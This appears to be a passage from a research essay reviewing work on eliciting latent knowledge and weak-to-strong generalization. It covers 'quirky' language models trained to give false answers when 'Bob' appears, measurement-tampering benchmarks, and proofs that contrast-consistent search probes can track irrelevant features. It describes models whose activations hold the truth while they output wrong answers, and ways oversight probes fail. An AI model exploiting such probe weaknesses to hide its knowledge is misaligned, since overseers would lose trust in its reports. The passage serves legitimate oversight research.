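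They also built artificial supervisors. Some used a subset of the student's own features, which allowed the student to reproduce every mistake, while others made random mistakes. Students generalised better when the mistakes were harder to imitate. This supports the explanation that S was difficult for these students to express, but it doesn't show that T was simple.

A later paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), set out to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It tested whether the similarity of the two models' answers predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

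Li and Cai's theory contains an example of the same effect. They consider several supervisors whose errors are equally large and unrelated to one another, and then rotate those errors relative to the student's features. The rotation changes which combination of supervisors produces the best student, because the student absorbs errors in some directions more than in others. Someone who looked only at the labels would combine the supervisors in the same way before and after the rotation.

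*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers systematically biased labels, such as medical labels that favour certain groups of patients or certain imaging devices. For linear regression, it derives the conditions on the data and the two learners under which a student will still outperform its teacher, and it proposes a remedy for cases in which the student does not. These conditions give no general reason to expect a student to learn the truth rather than its teacher's errors.

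Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors. They fine-tuned eight language models on 12 data sets each, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, and follows a false rule if it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so with Bob in the prompt the model accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

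The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice. The labels on those prompts fit two rules, "the correct answer" and "whatever this model is about to say", which give different answers only on prompts with Bob. On the prompts with Bob, probes on the middle layers still mostly gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, or 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Probes on later layers were less predictable.

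This is good evidence that a model can carry the right answer in its activations while giving a wrong one, and that correct labels can sometimes be used to find it. But the training favored this result, because the models had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and Mallen and colleagues then added Bob's errors by changing the weights as little as possible. The experiment therefore shows that the truth was prominent in these middle layers, but not whether it would be in a model trained only to predict Bob.

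*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the vault example. Its models learn to predict several measurements of an outcome, and the methods under test may train only on cases with accurate measurements. The methods must then predict the true outcome in cases where the measurements are misleading. Mallen and colleagues point out that nothing in this set-up teaches the models the true outcome. A method could therefore fail because the model never learned the true outcome, and that failure would not be evidence that S is simpler.

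### A consistency test that any rule can pass

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a model's knowledge without any labels. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe reads the activations for each text and gives it a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no". Training then tries to minimise

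[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would pass this test.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve zero loss under contrast-consistent search. Let *h* be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0, so a probe that only checks whether the number of letters is even gets a perfect score.

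Their second theorem has the same structure as grue. We can take any probe and replace *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ by 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ only on a chosen set of questions. The total doesn't change if the second term treats high and low probabilities alike, as it does in a corrected version that the paper uses. If the original probe follows T and the chosen questions are those where D holds, the new probe follows T ⊕ D, which is S, and the test cannot distinguish it from the original.

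The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may never find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that inductive bias determines which probe training finds, so they also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

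Simplicity could explain this result as well as prominence, since "ends in Banana" is a short rule in almost any language. But the model that labelled the poems never found "contains the word sun", which is about equally short. The comparison is only suggestive because the methods and models differ, but it counts against description length in English or Python as the explanation for both results.

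Another experiment added a character's opinion to the prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This seems to support S, but the paper also suggests that the probe may only have been checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. The two interpretations agree on every prompt in the experiment, so the researchers can't tell from their data which is correct.

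In a less obvious version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and was always right except when the topic was a company, but it included no opinion about the text in question. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, and most of the rest gave the right one. The probes had the same model, data and objective and differed only in their random starting weights, so neither the truth nor Alice's rule was reliably easier to find.

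Mallen and colleagues saw a similar weakness with the quirky models. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the examples together, because the mixture of names gave it more ways to be consistent.

### Exclusive-ors inside language models

A linear probe can follow S only if the activations represent S linearly. Representing T and D separately isn't enough, because a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or. Sam Marks, a winner of the ELK contest, expected language models to contain very few exclusive-ors of unrelated features. He tested this in a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, and found many.

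Marks used statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. He then trained linear probes on one layer of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes detected whether the statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They were also almost perfect on the exclusive-or of the two, for which the model has no obvious use. Probes for the exclusive-or of truth and "not" also worked.

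This is close to a grue speaker's vocabulary inside a neural network, because "true" and "true, but flipped when D holds" may both be directions that a probe can read. We can work out which one a probe would choose in a simple case. Let 1 stand for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the activations contain T multiplied by a size α and S multiplied by a size β, in separate directions. The probe trains on cases in which D never holds, with equal numbers of yes and no, and ends up with the smallest weights that reproduce the labels. These weights are α/(α² + β²) for T's direction and β/(α² + β²) for S's. Where D holds and the true answer is yes, the output is

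(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

| Size of T (α) | Size of S (β) | Weights on T and S | Output when T is yes and S is no | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 | T |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | Neither |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | −0.6 | S |

All three probes fit the training labels exactly. Where D holds, the probe's output follows the more prominent feature, but with less confidence than in training. When the features are the same size, the output favors neither, which led Marks to worry that probes would fail whenever any feature that was constant in training changes afterwards.

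In practice, probes often do better than that. Marks trained a truth probe on statements beginning with "Alice", and it also worked on those beginning with "Bob", probably because basic features are larger than their exclusive-ors. "Not" and "Alice" corresponded to the first and third strongest patterns of variation in the activations, while their exclusive-or was visible only from about the sixth. Probes transferred much worse from plain to negated statements.

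Others disagreed about how general the finding is. One commenter repeated the experiment on a different model, with the names and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features. Probes for each feature scored above 90%, but a probe for the exclusive-or never scored above 75%. A probe for "either or both" would also score 75%, because it agrees with exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. The commenter had low confidence in this result, but it suggests that not every model contains every exclusive-or.

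The exclusive-ors also don't come from the architecture alone. When Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, the probe for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" no longer beat the 75% accuracy that "either or both" would give. Another commenter passed artificial data through small random networks and found exclusive-ors only when each input feature appeared in many copies. A popular explanation in the discussion is interference, in which a model computes many features with the same units. The model would then represent one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe could detect the difference.

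*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a reason why probes might still prefer the basic feature. It studied a small network trained to compute "and" for every pair of its inputs, and found that other combinations could also be read from it. The squared weights on the network's four groups of units add up to about 267 for reading an exclusive-or and 46 for reading a plain input, so a penalty on large weights would usually select the plain input. But that input was plain because the researchers had supplied it as a separate number. If they had supplied the exclusive-or instead, the advantage would presumably have reversed, as it did for the single unit with recoded inputs.

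A successful probe therefore says little about prominence. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, separate the two by also running the prediction backwards, from the known quantities to the activations. In a simulation with two quantities and networks 1,024 units wide, probes could read both quantities almost perfectly, whether or not anyone had trained the network:

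| Network | Share of the activations' variation that the two quantities explain |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 20% |
| Trained | 78% |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 99% |

Kutluozen and colleagues found that six pretrained image models fall between a random network and one in which the tested quantities dominate. They did not test language models or truth, but one could apply the backward measure to both T and S before training a probe to choose between them.

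Even this measure depends on how a model happens to store its results. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, if two models with linear output layers of the same width always produce the same scores, an invertible linear map connects their final activations. The map can stretch some directions and shrink others. If we make S's direction four times as large in the first row of the table of probes, and divide the output layer's weights on that direction by four, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. But α is still 2 and β is now 4, so a new probe with the smallest possible weights follows S.

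Lee and Kondor recommend families of probes that remain the same under such changes of coordinates, as the family of linear probes does. Any rule a probe could read before the change is then still readable afterwards, but training may choose a different one, because stretching the coordinates can change how heavily a rule's weights are penalised. The two models behave identically, so only the prominence of their features can make T the simpler rule for one and S the simpler rule for the other.

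### Changing the representation and nothing else

An experiment to separate simplicity from prominence would have to keep the labels fixed, change how a model represents T and S, and measure whether the learned rule changes. Both rules must remain readable from the representation, or the test would only show what happens when one is missing. The experimenters also need cases, held out of training, in which D holds and they know the correct answer. If the model learns T however its features are arranged, something more than prominence favours T. If it learns whichever rule has the larger feature, the original result depended on how that model represented the two rules.

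The experiments so far meet only some of these conditions. The probes for negated sentences used the same labels in different layers, but the early layers may have lacked one of the rules. The comparison of base and chat models changed the representation, but chatbot training also changes many other things. The quirky models could serve as a starting point, because they include cases where the experimenters know both answers.

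Methods for changing a representation already exist. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique by Casademunt and colleagues that deletes chosen directions from a model's activations while it trains. Deletion is too drastic for this test because it can make a rule unavailable. The paper's own method instead blocks the link between a concept and the labels but leaves the concept in the model. An experimenter could also enlarge or shrink one direction, or vary the penalty on large weights during earlier training. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, varying that penalty changed prominence without affecting readability.

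The formula with α and β already predicts how enlarging S's direction affects a linear probe. The effect when the whole model trains is still an open question, because the other layers can then adapt to the change. Experimenters could enlarge the direction step by step and record how large it is when the model switches from T to S on cases where D holds. They would need many random starts, because the CCS probes for Alice's opinion split almost evenly. They would also need a control in which they enlarge an irrelevant direction by the same factor. If doubling S's direction caused the switch, T's advantage would be slight. If the switch took a thousandfold increase in models with different training histories, it would be much harder to attribute the preference for T to the way one model happened to store its features.
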